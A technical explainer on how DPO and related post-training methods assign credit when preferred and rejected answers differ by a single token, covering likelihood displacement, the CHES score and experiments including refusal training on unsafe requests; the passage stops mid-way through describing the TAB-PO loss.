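# Teaching language models corrections that turn on a single token

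## How models learn from right and wrong answers

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, each time picking a piece that is likely to come next. Its developers train it in two broad phases. In pretraining, it learns to predict very large amounts of ordinary text. In post-training, it learns from examples of good answers and from feedback on whether its own answers are right or wrong, or which of them are better. Most of this feedback applies to a whole answer, but the error can be as small as one digit. Training then has to use a judgment of the whole answer to correct that one spot. Researchers use the term credit assignment for the general problem of working out which parts of an answer caused its success or failure.

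One problem in MATH500, a benchmark of 500 competition-style questions, asks for the sum of the distinct prime divisors of A, where A is the sum of the positive divisors of 500. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, correctly finds that A is 1092, but then factorises it as 2 × 2 × 7 × 7 × 13 and answers 22. The correct factorisation is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13, so the answer should be 2 + 3 + 7 + 13 = 25. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the source of this example, traces the failure to a single 7.

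The model's solution and a copy with a 3 in place of the first 7 form a preference pair when the copy is marked as preferred and the original as rejected. This is a near-identical pair because the two solutions differ so little. They differ by one digit if they stop right after the factorisation, and by a few more if they continue to the end, since the list of primes and the total have to change too.

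### Tokens and probabilities

The pieces a model writes are tokens: words, parts of words, or single characters such as the 7. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on everything before it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

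Here x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer. In practice people take the logarithm of the product, so the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

For example, suppose that after "1092 = 2 × 2 ×" the model gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 3 a probability of 0.3. The logarithms are −0.51 and −1.20. If the rest of the solution adds about −40 in both cases, the two solutions score −40.5 and −41.2. The right and wrong solutions then differ by only 0.7 in a total of about 40. Because the model usually draws its next token at random from these probabilities, it may write 3 on one attempt and 7 on the next.

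### What training does with an answer

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a good answer and raises the probability of each token in it. *DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 paper on training models for mathematics, compares methods by the weight each one puts on a token's log-probability, and gives that weight as 1 for every token in supervised fine-tuning. The effect still differs between tokens, because a token that the model already predicts with probability 0.99 has almost no room to rise, while the 3, at 0.3, has plenty. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use the rejected solution, so the 7 becomes less likely only because the probabilities at that position must add up to 1.

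A reward model does use both solutions. It is a second model that reads a prompt x and an answer y and gives the answer a score, r(x, y). Lambert explains that in the usual design, a small extra layer turns the model's internal state at the last token into one number. The reward model is trained on preference pairs using the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a judge prefers the first answer to the second as σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are their scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For the factorisation pair, the reward model has to learn to give clearly different scores to two nearly identical texts.

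In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, learns from answers it generates itself. A scorer rates each answer, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scorer can be a reward model or, where answers are easy to check, a program that compares the final number with the correct answer. A penalty usually keeps the policy from drifting too far from the reference model, a frozen earlier copy of the policy. Current post-training commonly combines supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

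Older systems used an additional network, the value function, to estimate at every token how well the answer was going. *DeepSeekMath* dropped it because it needed about as much memory and computation as the policy and was hard to make accurate at each token when only the last token received a score. Its replacement, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in that paper), scores each one, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation. Every token in an answer gets the same resulting number, called the advantage. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) notes that this also holds when answers are scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

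Suppose the model attempts the divisor problem eight times and reaches the correct answer, 25, twice. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in the two right solutions gets an advantage of about +1.73, and every token in the six wrong ones gets about −0.58. In a wrong solution, that negative advantage applies to the 7 and equally to the correct statement that A is 1092. The eight advantages sum to zero, so if all eight solutions opened with the same words and had the same length, the updates on those shared words would cancel, leaving only the updates from the point where the solutions diverge onward. Real samples rarely match this closely.

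### The DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, trains the policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual goal of reinforcement learning, a high reward minus β times the drift from the reference model. The best possible policy for that goal has a known form:

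π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is far too expensive to compute, as it runs over every possible answer. But solve the equation for the reward and the result is r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, and both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What is left is a loss, a quantity that training tries to make small:

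L = −E { log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] ) }

E is the average over the pairs in the data set, x is the prompt, y⁺ is the preferred answer, and y⁻ is the rejected answer. π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and σ is the same squeezing function as before. β sets how strongly the method keeps the policy close to the reference model; Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default. Each answer's implicit reward is β times the logarithm of its ratio. The reward is positive if training has made the answer more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less likely.

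For a given β, this formula uses only four numbers from each pair: the log-probability of each answer under the policy and under the reference model. Each log-probability is a sum over the answer's tokens, and the loss function in the published code receives these sums but no per-token values. The loss therefore doesn't depend on which tokens produced a change in the sum. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is 0.693. With β at 0.1, raising the log-probability of the 3 by 1 and lowering that of the 7 by 1 reduces the loss to 0.598. Raising the log-probability of each of twenty later tokens in the preferred solution by 0.1 reduces the loss by the same amount, even though the model remains as likely as before to write the 7.

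The label doesn't mark where the two answers differ. Each training example contains a prompt, two answers and which of them is preferred. Comparing the answers would reveal the differing digit, but the standard loss has no input for that information. Its gradient pushes up the probability of the whole preferred answer and pushes down that of the whole rejected answer, with the same weight on both. That weight is larger when the policy ranks the two answers the wrong way round.

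DPO may still be able to find the digit. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) wrote the same loss as a sum over tokens, with an implicit reward for each token, and argued that training on whole answers can fit token-level rewards. The loss allows the change to be spread across tokens in many ways. How a network spreads it depends on how its parameters tie tokens together and on what the other pairs in the data have in common.

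### Whole answers, steps and tokens

Feedback on a solution can be given once for the whole answer, for each step, or for each token. Papers name these levels differently. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, counts a single step of reasoning as a "segment" and uses "step" for a complete response or a call to an outside tool. Here, "step" means a step of reasoning, often one line of a written solution.

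Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first thorough comparison of the two on word problems. Their annotators marked the first step with a major mistake, and the steps before it were counted as correct and that step and all later ones as incorrect. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label each step in order and stop at the first wrong one. They point out that stopping there makes the two kinds of supervision easier to compare. Both give the same information about a correct solution, and both reveal that an incorrect solution contains a mistake, but only process supervision shows where the mistake is.

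Process labels locate an error only to the line. In the divisor problem, the label marks the whole factorisation as wrong, including two 2s and a 13 that are correct. Scoring by steps can also penalise correct steps. In the process-supervised version of GRPO, a token's advantage is the sum of the scores of its own step and all later steps, so the correct line that finds A = 1092 also receives the bad score of the factorisation below it.

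A reward model's output can be more fine-grained than the feedback it learned from. An outcome reward model often scores every token, but its training copies one label, right or wrong, onto all the tokens of a solution, so the model has to infer any finer distinctions. A process reward model learns from labels on individual steps, which at least partly show where the errors are.

Even with feedback on single tokens, it is not obvious which token to mark in this example. The solution first differs from the preferred one at the first 7. But "2 × 2 × 7" is still fine, because 7 divides 1092 and the solution could continue with × 3 × 13. The line becomes false only at the second 7. So the token where two answers first differ can be different from the error token, the one at which the text first states something false.

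### Four questions about a correction

Suppose a developer trains on the pair and wants to know whether it worked. There are at least four things to check.

One way to test whether the model has stopped making this error is to give it the same problem again and see whether it writes the 3. This is the easiest test to pass, since the model only needs to memorise one line.

Testing whether a model has learned to factorise or has just picked up a habit requires problems outside the training data, including some where the habit gives the wrong result. A model that had only learned to write 3 after "2 × 2 ×" would factorise 924 correctly, as 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 11, but would get 1100 (2 × 2 × 5 × 5 × 11) wrong.

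One can test whether the trained model can locate the error by asking it to point to the mistake, or by computing the implicit reward of each token and looking for a dip at the 7. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other, or do badly on both and still answer 25.

Training on one digit changes parameters that the model uses for everything else, so it may damage the rest of the model's behaviour. The DPO loss rewards only the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so even the preferred answer can become less likely while the gap grows. Lambert warns of this effect, known as likelihood displacement, in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training.

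Good results on one of these tests are weak evidence about the others. Uesato and colleagues compared a model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone with one trained to imitate solutions written by people. The two got nearly the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. Among solutions with correct final answers, human raters found at least one faulty step in 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's. Checking only final answers could not have revealed this gap, though its size is uncertain because the raters disagreed often enough to leave wide, overlapping ranges around both figures.

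## What the mathematics says about a pair that differs by one token

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the gradient of the DPO loss is a sum over positions. For a near-identical pair, that sum shows which positions receive a training signal and helps explain how the preferred token can become less likely in training meant to favour it.

### The gradient, position by position

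For a single pair the gradient is

∇L = −βc { ∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x) }

where the weight c is σ of the rejected answer's implicit reward minus the preferred answer's. It starts at 0.5 and multiplies every position equally, so it has no bearing on which tokens the update reaches.

If both solutions to the earlier divisor problem are cut off after the factorisation, the preferred one ends in 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13 and the rejected one in 2 × 2 × 7 × 7 × 13. They differ only in the third factor, and share the opening up to "2 × 2 ×" and the ending "× 7 × 13".

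Before the token that differs, both answers have the same token after the same text at every position, so their gradient terms are identical and cancel exactly. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a variant of DPO for structured records, derives this cancellation and points out that DPO therefore gives no direct help with tokens in this opening that the model predicts with low confidence.

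At the position where the pair differs, both tokens follow the same text. A language model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The derivative of log p(3) is 1 − p(3) with respect to the logit of 3, and −p(b) with respect to the logit of any other token b. The derivatives of log p(7) have the same form. Subtracting them from those of log p(3) cancels the probabilities and leaves +1 for the logit of 3, −1 for the logit of 7 and 0 for every other logit, so the update at this position is exactly the correction a developer would want.

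The ending's tokens are the same in both answers, but their gradients don't cancel because one copy follows a 3 and the other follows a 7. DPO raises the probability of 7 after "2 × 2 × 3 ×" and lowers the probability of 7 after "2 × 2 × 7 ×". Those are two different predictions, usually with different probabilities. The same is true of the multiplication signs and the 13. Fodeh and colleagues use the term "gradient dilution" for the share of the update that goes to tokens that don't affect whether the answer is correct.

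A shared opening does not dilute the signal, however long it is. Only tokens after the first difference can, and some do so more than others. A token that the model predicts with near certainty in both answers contributes almost nothing. A token's contributions from the two answers also nearly cancel if the network responds to both contexts in almost the same way.

The signal in the ending is sometimes useful. In this pair, the second 7 of the rejected solution is the error token, and DPO lowers its probability in the context where it is wrong.

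### Why a fall requires shared parameters

Suppose every logit, after every possible text, were a parameter of its own. An update of size s would then raise the logit of 3 by s and lower the logit of 7 by s. The log-probability of 3 would change by

s × (1 − p(3) + p(7))

With p(3) at 0.3 and p(7) at 0.6, the log-probability of 3 rises by 1.3s, that of 7 falls by 0.7s, and that of every other token rises by 0.3s. The factor in brackets can't be negative, because p(3) is at most 1. The preferred ending would also become more likely, since the rejected ending would have separate logits. With free logits, the preferred answer could therefore only become more likely. Likelihood displacement requires parameters that are shared across tokens or contexts.

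Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) analyse this kind of pair in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. They find that, in the preferred response, training leaves the probability of the opening tokens unchanged, raises that of the differing token and lowers that of every token in the ending. The fall depends partly on their formula, which in effect lets the rejected ending change the same logits as the preferred ending. It also depends on an assumption they take from Pal and colleagues (2024), that each ending token is more likely after the preferred token than after the rejected one, and every alternative to that ending token is less likely.

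Suppose the model gives an ending token probability 0.9 in the preferred answer and 0.6 in the rejected one, and a single other token has the remaining probability in each case. The paper's formula gives a change of (0.1)(0.6 − 0.9) − (0.1)(0.4 − 0.1) = −0.06 per unit of step size. One such token offsets little of the gain of 1.3 at the differing digit, but 22 of them outweigh it and make the preferred answer as a whole less likely.

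If the ending is more probable after the rejected token, the sign flips, and swapping the two probabilities in the same formula gives +0.24. It isn't obvious which case applies to the divisor problem, since Llama gave a second 7 a reasonably high probability after the first. Running the model once over each answer would show which case applies to any given pair.

Yuan and colleagues also tested the effect of the ending's length by training GPT-2 small, an early, very small language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. The preferred answer was "Positive" or "Negative", either alone or followed by a shared ending such as "sentiment" or "sentiment based on my judgement". The preferred answer's log-probability rose when the answer was a single word, fell with the short ending, and fell further with the long one. The analysis predicts this order, though the experiment covers only one simple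 task.

A more general condition covers any pair and any network. Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities with respect to all the model's parameters, and η for the learning rate. After one small step,

change in log π(y⁺ | x) ≈ ηβc (‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻)

change in log π(y⁻ | x) ≈ ηβc (g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²)

The margin between the two answers changes by ηβc‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative. The preferred answer's probability still falls whenever g⁺·g⁻ exceeds ‖g⁺‖². Near-identical answers share much of their gradient, so those two quantities are often close, and a modest imbalance can determine whether the probability rises or falls.

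### A worked example with three tokens

In a real network, the last layer computes the logit of token z as the inner product h · W_z. The hidden state h is a vector that the network computes from the text so far, and W_z is the token's unembedding, a vector that stays the same in every context. All the logits depend on the same h, so changing h changes them all at once.

In this example, the vectors have two dimensions, the vocabulary has three tokens and the hidden state h is (8.67, 2.89). The unembeddings are fixed, so training can change only h.

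| Token | Unembedding | Probability | Rate of change of log-probability | Probability after a step of 1 | Probability after a step of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | (1, 1) | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Rejected | (1, 0) | 0.05 | −1.05 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Third | (0, 3) | 0.05 | +1.95 | 0.29 | 0.75 |

The margin between the preferred and rejected log-probabilities is (W⁺ − W⁻) · h, where W⁺ and W⁻ are the two tokens' unembeddings. Training moves h in the direction that increases this margin fastest, which is W⁺ − W⁻ = (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1). A small step ε in that direction adds ε to the preferred token's logit, nothing to the rejected token's and 3ε to the third token's. Each token's log-probability changes by the change in its logit minus the probability-weighted average of the three changes, which is (0.90 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × 3)ε = 1.05ε. The table gives the resulting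 rates per unit of ε.

The margin, which is what training measures, grows by 1 per unit step throughout. A step of 2 therefore increases it as much as raising the log-probability of the right token by 1 and lowering that of the wrong token by 1. But after this step, the probability of the right token has dropped to 0.25, and an unrelated token has become the most likely.

The preferred token's probability can fall because its unembedding shares a component with the rejected token's. Both have a 1 in the first coordinate, which cancels in the difference and leaves only the second coordinate. The third token's second coordinate is three times as large as the preferred token's. The preferred token's probability falls whenever its logit rises by less than the weighted average across the vocabulary, which could never happen with only two tokens.

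This result depends heavily on holding the unembeddings fixed. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) derives the rate of change when the hidden state and the unembeddings both train. Its formula gives the same −0.05 plus (1 − p⁺ + p⁻)‖h‖², where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of the preferred and rejected tokens. In this example the added term is 0.15 × 83.5, or about 12.5, so the preferred token's probability would rise steeply. The example proves that the probability can fall, but it is little evidence of how often that happens.

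Razin and colleagues also prove that in the reverse case, where the hidden state stays fixed and only the unembeddings train, training on a single pair of one-token answers can never lower the preferred token's probability. Ren and Sutherland (2024) showed that pushing down an unlikely rejected token moves probability mostly to tokens that are already likely, and suggested that this squeezing effect causes likelihood displacement. But they analysed a model with a fixed hidden state, where, as Razin and colleagues show, the upward push on the preferred token always makes up for the squeeze. The movement of the hidden state therefore has to be part of the explanation. In practice the hidden state and the unembeddings change together, so only experiments can show whether the preferred token gains or loses probability. In Razin and colleagues' runs on single prompts with one-token answers, it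 lost probability every time.

By the same analysis, the tokens outside the pair that gain most are those with the largest inner product W_z · (W⁺ − W⁻). Unembeddings tend to encode meaning, so subtracting those of two similar tokens removes the meaning they share and can leave a direction that has little to do with the preferred token. Razin and colleagues use this to explain how training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. The tokens 3 and 7 are also similar, and the algebra does not guarantee that the difference between their unembeddings favours 3 over every other digit.

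A common remedy is to add a supervised term to the loss, with weight λ, that rewards a high log π(y⁺ | x). This term adds λ‖g⁺‖², which is never negative, to the rate of change of log π(y⁺ | x). In the three-token example, ‖g⁺‖² is only 0.005 because a token with probability 0.90 has a small gradient. With β at 0.1, λ would have to exceed 0.5 just to stop log π(y⁺ | x) from falling at first.

### The CHES score

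For answers longer than one token, Razin and colleagues use a simplification called the unconstrained features model. It treats the hidden state after every possible text as a free parameter vector, as if no network computed it. The unembeddings are also trained, and all contexts share them. Training runs on a single pair in very small steps.

Under these assumptions, the rate of change of log π(y⁺ | x) contains the unembedding terms from the example, at the first token where the answers differ. It also contains a part that is never negative, and a part made of inner products between hidden states. Write h⁺ₖ for the hidden state from which the model predicts the k-th token of the preferred answer, and h⁻ⱼ for the one from which it predicts the j-th token of the rejected answer. The hidden states pull the preferred answer down by

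Σₖ Σⱼ α⁻ₖⱼ (h⁺ₖ · h⁻ⱼ) − Σₖ Σⱼ α⁺ₖⱼ (h⁺ₖ · h⁺ⱼ)

The coefficients α lie between −2 and 2 and depend on the model's predicted probabilities. Razin and colleagues found them mostly positive across three models and two data sets, so they set them all to one. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

CHES = (Σₖ h⁺ₖ) · (Σⱼ h⁻ⱼ) − ‖Σₖ h⁺ₖ‖²

The first bracket sums the hidden states over the preferred answer, and the second sums them over the rejected answer. Their inner product is large when the two sums are long and point the same way. The last term subtracts the squared length of the preferred sum, which is why the score is called "centered". A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly, and the theory predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. This prediction held in Razin and colleagues' training runs.

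Call the two sums S⁺ and S⁻, so that CHES = S⁺ · (S⁻ − S⁺). For a near-identical pair, the hidden states in the opening are the same in both answers, so they cancel in S⁻ − S⁺. The hidden state at the differing position also cancels, because the model computes it before it reads the differing token. If the answers stop at that token, the score is exactly zero. If an ending follows, only its hidden states contribute to the difference.

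Two quite different answers of equal length would typically score well below zero, so near-identical pairs rank as highly similar. A pair with a long rejected answer can still rank higher, because almost all inner products between hidden states in current models are positive, and the extra tokens inflate the score. To correct for this, Razin and colleagues also define a length-normalised version, which divides the first term by the product of the two lengths and the second by the square of the preferred answer's length. When the two answers are equally long, this only rescales the score.

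The CHES score sets every coefficient to one, which is a rough approximation for these pairs in particular. At the differing digit, with probabilities of 0.3 for 3, 0.6 for 7 and 0.1 for one other token, the exact coefficients are α⁻ = −0.44 and α⁺ = 0.86. They push the preferred answer up by 1.30 times ‖h‖², yet the score counts this position as zero. For the ending token, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the coefficients are 0.08 and 0.02. If the two hidden states are nearly equal, the net effect is −0.06 times ‖h‖², which matches the number from Yuan and colleagues' formula. Unlike the score, the full theorem therefore distinguishes the helpful digit from the harmful ending.

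The assumption of free hidden states is also weakest for pairs that differ by one token. In the theory, training can move the hidden state after "2 × 2 × 3 ×" without directly moving the one after "2 × 2 × 7 ×". In a transformer, the standard design for language models, the same weights compute both states from almost identical text. The analysis leaves out this sharing, which is probably strongest in near-identical pairs.

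For one-token answers, Razin and colleagues show that every other pair in the data set also adds a term to the rate of change. That term is proportional to a coefficient times the inner product of the two prompts' hidden states. They found the inner product to be almost always positive, but the coefficient is negative if the other pair's rejected token is this pair's preferred token. Suppose a second pair corrects a factorisation of 1100 from 2 × 2 × 3 to 2 × 2 × 5. Its rejected token is 3, so training on it also pushes 3 down in the factorisation of 1092. If the model gives 3 a probability of 0.3 there and 5 a probability of 0.05, the coefficient is −1 + 0.3 − 0.05 = −0.75. The conflict eases only as the model's hidden states for the two problems become less alike, which means the model has to represent whatever makes 3 right for 1092 and wrong for 1100.

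Training on another pair can lower the probability of the 3, even if the two pairs have no token in common. This happens when the other pair's preferred token is more likely than its rejected token in the context of 1092.

Rafailov and colleagues point out in *From r to Q* that the implicit reward, averaged over what the reference model would write, equals −β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from that model, so the average is negative once the policy has moved at all. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers first, which makes those answers typical of what it writes. This is another reason to expect their probability to fall on average. It can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues also observed displacement without the fine-tuning phase.

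### A model that ignores word order

Free logits are one extreme, with no sharing. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, work out the opposite extreme, a bag-of-words model. Each token has the same score at every position, regardless of what came before, so the probability of an answer depends only on how often each token occurs in it.

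In such a model, DPO changes the scores in proportion to the difference between the two answers' token counts. For the factorisation pair, the score of 3 goes up, the score of 7 goes down by the same amount and the other scores don't change. If we leave out the multiplication signs and assume a vocabulary of ten tokens with equal starting scores, each string of five factors has a probability of 1 in 100,000. Once the score of 3 has risen by 2 and that of 7 has fallen by 2, the probability of the preferred string 2, 2, 3, 7, 13 drops to about 1 in 900,000, while that of 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 rises to 2.4%. The preferred string contains one 3 and one 7, so the two score changes cancel, but its probability still falls because 3 has become more probable at the expense of the other tokens.

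Fisch and colleagues prove two general versions of this, starting from equal scores. If the answers differ in the counts of more than one token, as they do after any substitution, an upper bound on the preferred answer's probability falls at every step. Meanwhile, probability moves from the preferred answer to strings that repeat a single token, the one whose count in the preferred answer most exceeds its count in the other. They also note that the preferred answer loses probability faster when the two answers are similar.

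The upper bound is weak evidence about the probability, because it starts at 1 while the probability starts near zero. A five-token preferred answer with one 3 and no 7 would gain probability at first, then start to lose it once the score of 3 had risen by about 1. Real language models can also raise the probability of 3 in one context without raising it everywhere. The bag-of-words model is useful mainly for showing what complete sharing would do, and actual networks lie somewhere between that model and free logits.

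### Representing the right credit and learning it

All of this concerns how DPO can go wrong. *From r to Q* also contains a more hopeful theorem about what DPO is able to express. Suppose the true preferences come from a token-level reward r(s, a), a number for each token a after each text s, and that a judge compares answers by their total rewards, using the Bradley–Terry formula. Rafailov and colleagues call two such rewards equivalent if they differ only by a term of this form:

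r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s, a) − Φ(s)

Φ can be any function of the text so far, and Φ(s, a) is its value once a has been added to s. When the changes in Φ are summed along an answer, the intermediate values cancel, leaving Φ at the end minus Φ at the prompt. Both answers start from the same prompt, and Φ is zero at the end of a finished answer, so r and r′ produce the same preferences and have the same best policy.

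The theorem holds for any reference model and any positive β. Every token-level reward of this kind is equivalent to β log(π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) for some policy π. DPO's implicit rewards can therefore represent any pattern of credit over tokens, up to this equivalence.

The equivalent version can be more informative than the original. Suppose a solution earns 1 at its last token if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the opening is always the same, that writing 3 always leads to the right answer, and that any other digit always leads to a wrong one. If β is 1 and the reference probabilities are 0.3 for 3 and 0.6 for 7, the best policy writes 3 with probability 0.54 and 7 with probability 0.40. The implicit reward is then +0.58 for the 3, −0.42 for the first 7 and zero for every other token in the two solutions. The implicit reward therefore falls on the digit that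 decided the outcome, although the original reward came only at the end. In the wrong solution, that digit is the first 7, where the solution's prospects changed, rather than the second, where the line became false.

Training may not find this policy, because each label compares only two totals. If the answers differ in one digit and then share an ending of 20 tokens, each total includes 21 implicit rewards from the digit onward, and credit spread over the ending fits the label as well as credit on the digit. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that how close the learned credit comes to the true credit depends on the training data. They offer a coloured display of one altered summary as early evidence that DPO finds the errors, but the theorem doesn't imply that it will.

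Minimising the loss doesn't recover the true reward either. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label that always favours the 3 implies an infinite difference in reward. Fisch and colleagues analyse a finite set of pairs in which no answer appears twice and each answer has its own free parameter. The loss approaches its minimum as the rejected answers' probabilities go to zero, and the preferred answers' probabilities only have to stay above zero. A policy that wrote 3 once in a million attempts and never wrote 7 would have the same loss as one that always wrote 3. Changing β affects how quickly training approaches such a solution but doesn't rule it out. With free logits, gradient descent would not approach it, because the preferred token's probability could only rise, but with shared parameters that probability can also fall.

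Better data can remove some of the ambiguity. If both solutions stop right after the differing digit, no later tokens can receive credit, and the label bears on only two implicit rewards, one for the 3 and one for the 7. This determines where the correction applies, but not whether the probability lost by the 7 goes to the 3 or to some third token.

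## Controlled training on near-identical pairs

When DPO lowers the probability of a rejected token, other tokens must become more probable. Razin and colleagues measured which tokens gain probability in the simplest case, a single prompt with a pair of one-token answers, and then trained chat models on pairs of full-length answers that were often similar. Both experiments suggest that similar pairs are risky, but other researchers have found that smaller differences between the two answers produce better models.

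### One prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues trained the open models OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on prompts that gave a statement and asked whether the model would say it. The model answered with one token, such as Yes, Sure, No or Never. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on one-word answers to 1,000 such prompts, then ran DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt. They repeated each setting with ten prompts and reported only the runs in which the loss fell throughout, so unstable training can't explain the results.

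| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Largest fall in the preferred token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | other spellings of "no"; Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | other spellings of "no"; yes, Yeah |
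| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | other spellings of "sure"; Maybe, No, Never |

The preferred word's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. When the two answers were opposites, the lost probability went to other spellings of the preferred word, such as the lower-case form or the form with a leading space, which are separate tokens. When the answers were similar in meaning, some of it went to words that mean something else. This fits the unembedding theory from the previous section. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the unembeddings of "No" and "Never" has a component of length 0.16 along the direction of "No" and one of length 3.14 perpendicular to it.

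Each of these falls is the largest drop between any two training steps, and the preferred token's probability had often risen first, so the falls look worse than they are. In the OLMo-1B runs that trained the model to prefer Yes to No, the probability of Yes started at about 0.09, reached 0.96 and ended at 0.27. After 100 steps, the preferred token was more likely than at the start in four of the six settings. In the other two, most of the probability had moved to other spellings of the same word, so a reader would still have seen the right answer.

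The swing towards the opposite meaning was brief too. After five steps of training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average and was among the tokens that gained most in every run. By step 25, "Yes" had dropped out of the top three, and lower-case "no" had gained 0.90. The swing may still matter in practice, because ordinary training passes over each pair only a few times and could stop partway through it.

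Without the initial fine-tuning, the falls ranged from 0.10 to 0.99, though only Gemma-2B then gave notable probability to words with a different meaning.

### Training a model to refuse

To study full-length answers, Razin and colleagues used two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 435 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. They trained on 85% of the requests and kept the rest for testing. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to an answer that complied. If both answers were of the same type, a reward model chose the preferred one.

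The models already refused most of the requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. The only goal of the DPO training was to make the models refuse, but the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on the test requests. Picking the winner of tied pairs at random gave similar results. Refusal rates also fell when the researchers trained only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs in which both answers complied.

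Two refusals are similar in a looser sense than the two factorisations of 1092, because they have the same meaning but may share few words. The CHES score from the previous section can detect this similarity because it compares the model's internal states. To test the score, Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs of ordinary chat answers. The higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred answers lost.

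Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the loss, although Pal and colleagues had proposed a small edit distance as a cause. This is weak evidence about pairs that differ by one token, because the answers in that data set come from different models, so even its closest pairs probably differ by many tokens.

Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, about 18 pairs for each model. Training on these raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but refusals fell again when more were kept. Adding a supervised term to the DPO loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less than filtering did.

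Low-scoring pairs tended to contain one refusal and one compliant answer. The filter therefore removed both similar pairs and pairs with no useful difference, so the experiment doesn't show which kind did the harm.

Likelihood displacement alone doesn't explain the result either. Refusals rose after filtering even though the log-probability of the preferred answers still fell, by an average of 45.7 for Gemma and 27.7 for Llama, compared with 59.2 and 48.1 on the full data. Adding the supervised term made the preferred answers more likely but improved refusals less than filtering did. Which other answers gain probability seems to matter more. If the rejected answer complies with the request, making it less likely presumably makes similar answers less likely too.

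### Records that differ by one label

Fodeh and colleagues used pairs much more like the factorisation example. Their models read a text and write structured records in JSON, a data format full of brackets and field names. One data set, PV-Miner, contains messages between patients and clinicians, and the other, SciERC, contains scientific texts. A record might hold a label from a fixed list and the passage that supports it, or a link between two passages. The preferred answer is the correct set of records, and the rejected answer is a copy with one plausible error.

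To find plausible errors, they fine-tuned a model on correct records and counted which labels it confused on held-out texts. They then favoured records whose labels the model often got wrong, and swapped in a label it tended to choose instead. In other pairs, the rejected answer lacks a record, contains an extra one or has a wrong link. These automatic pairs make up 60% of the data, and the rest are based on cases that human annotators had found ambiguous.

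Their method, TAB-PO, adds this term to the DPO loss:

λ × (average of −log p over the preferred answer's tokens with p < τ)

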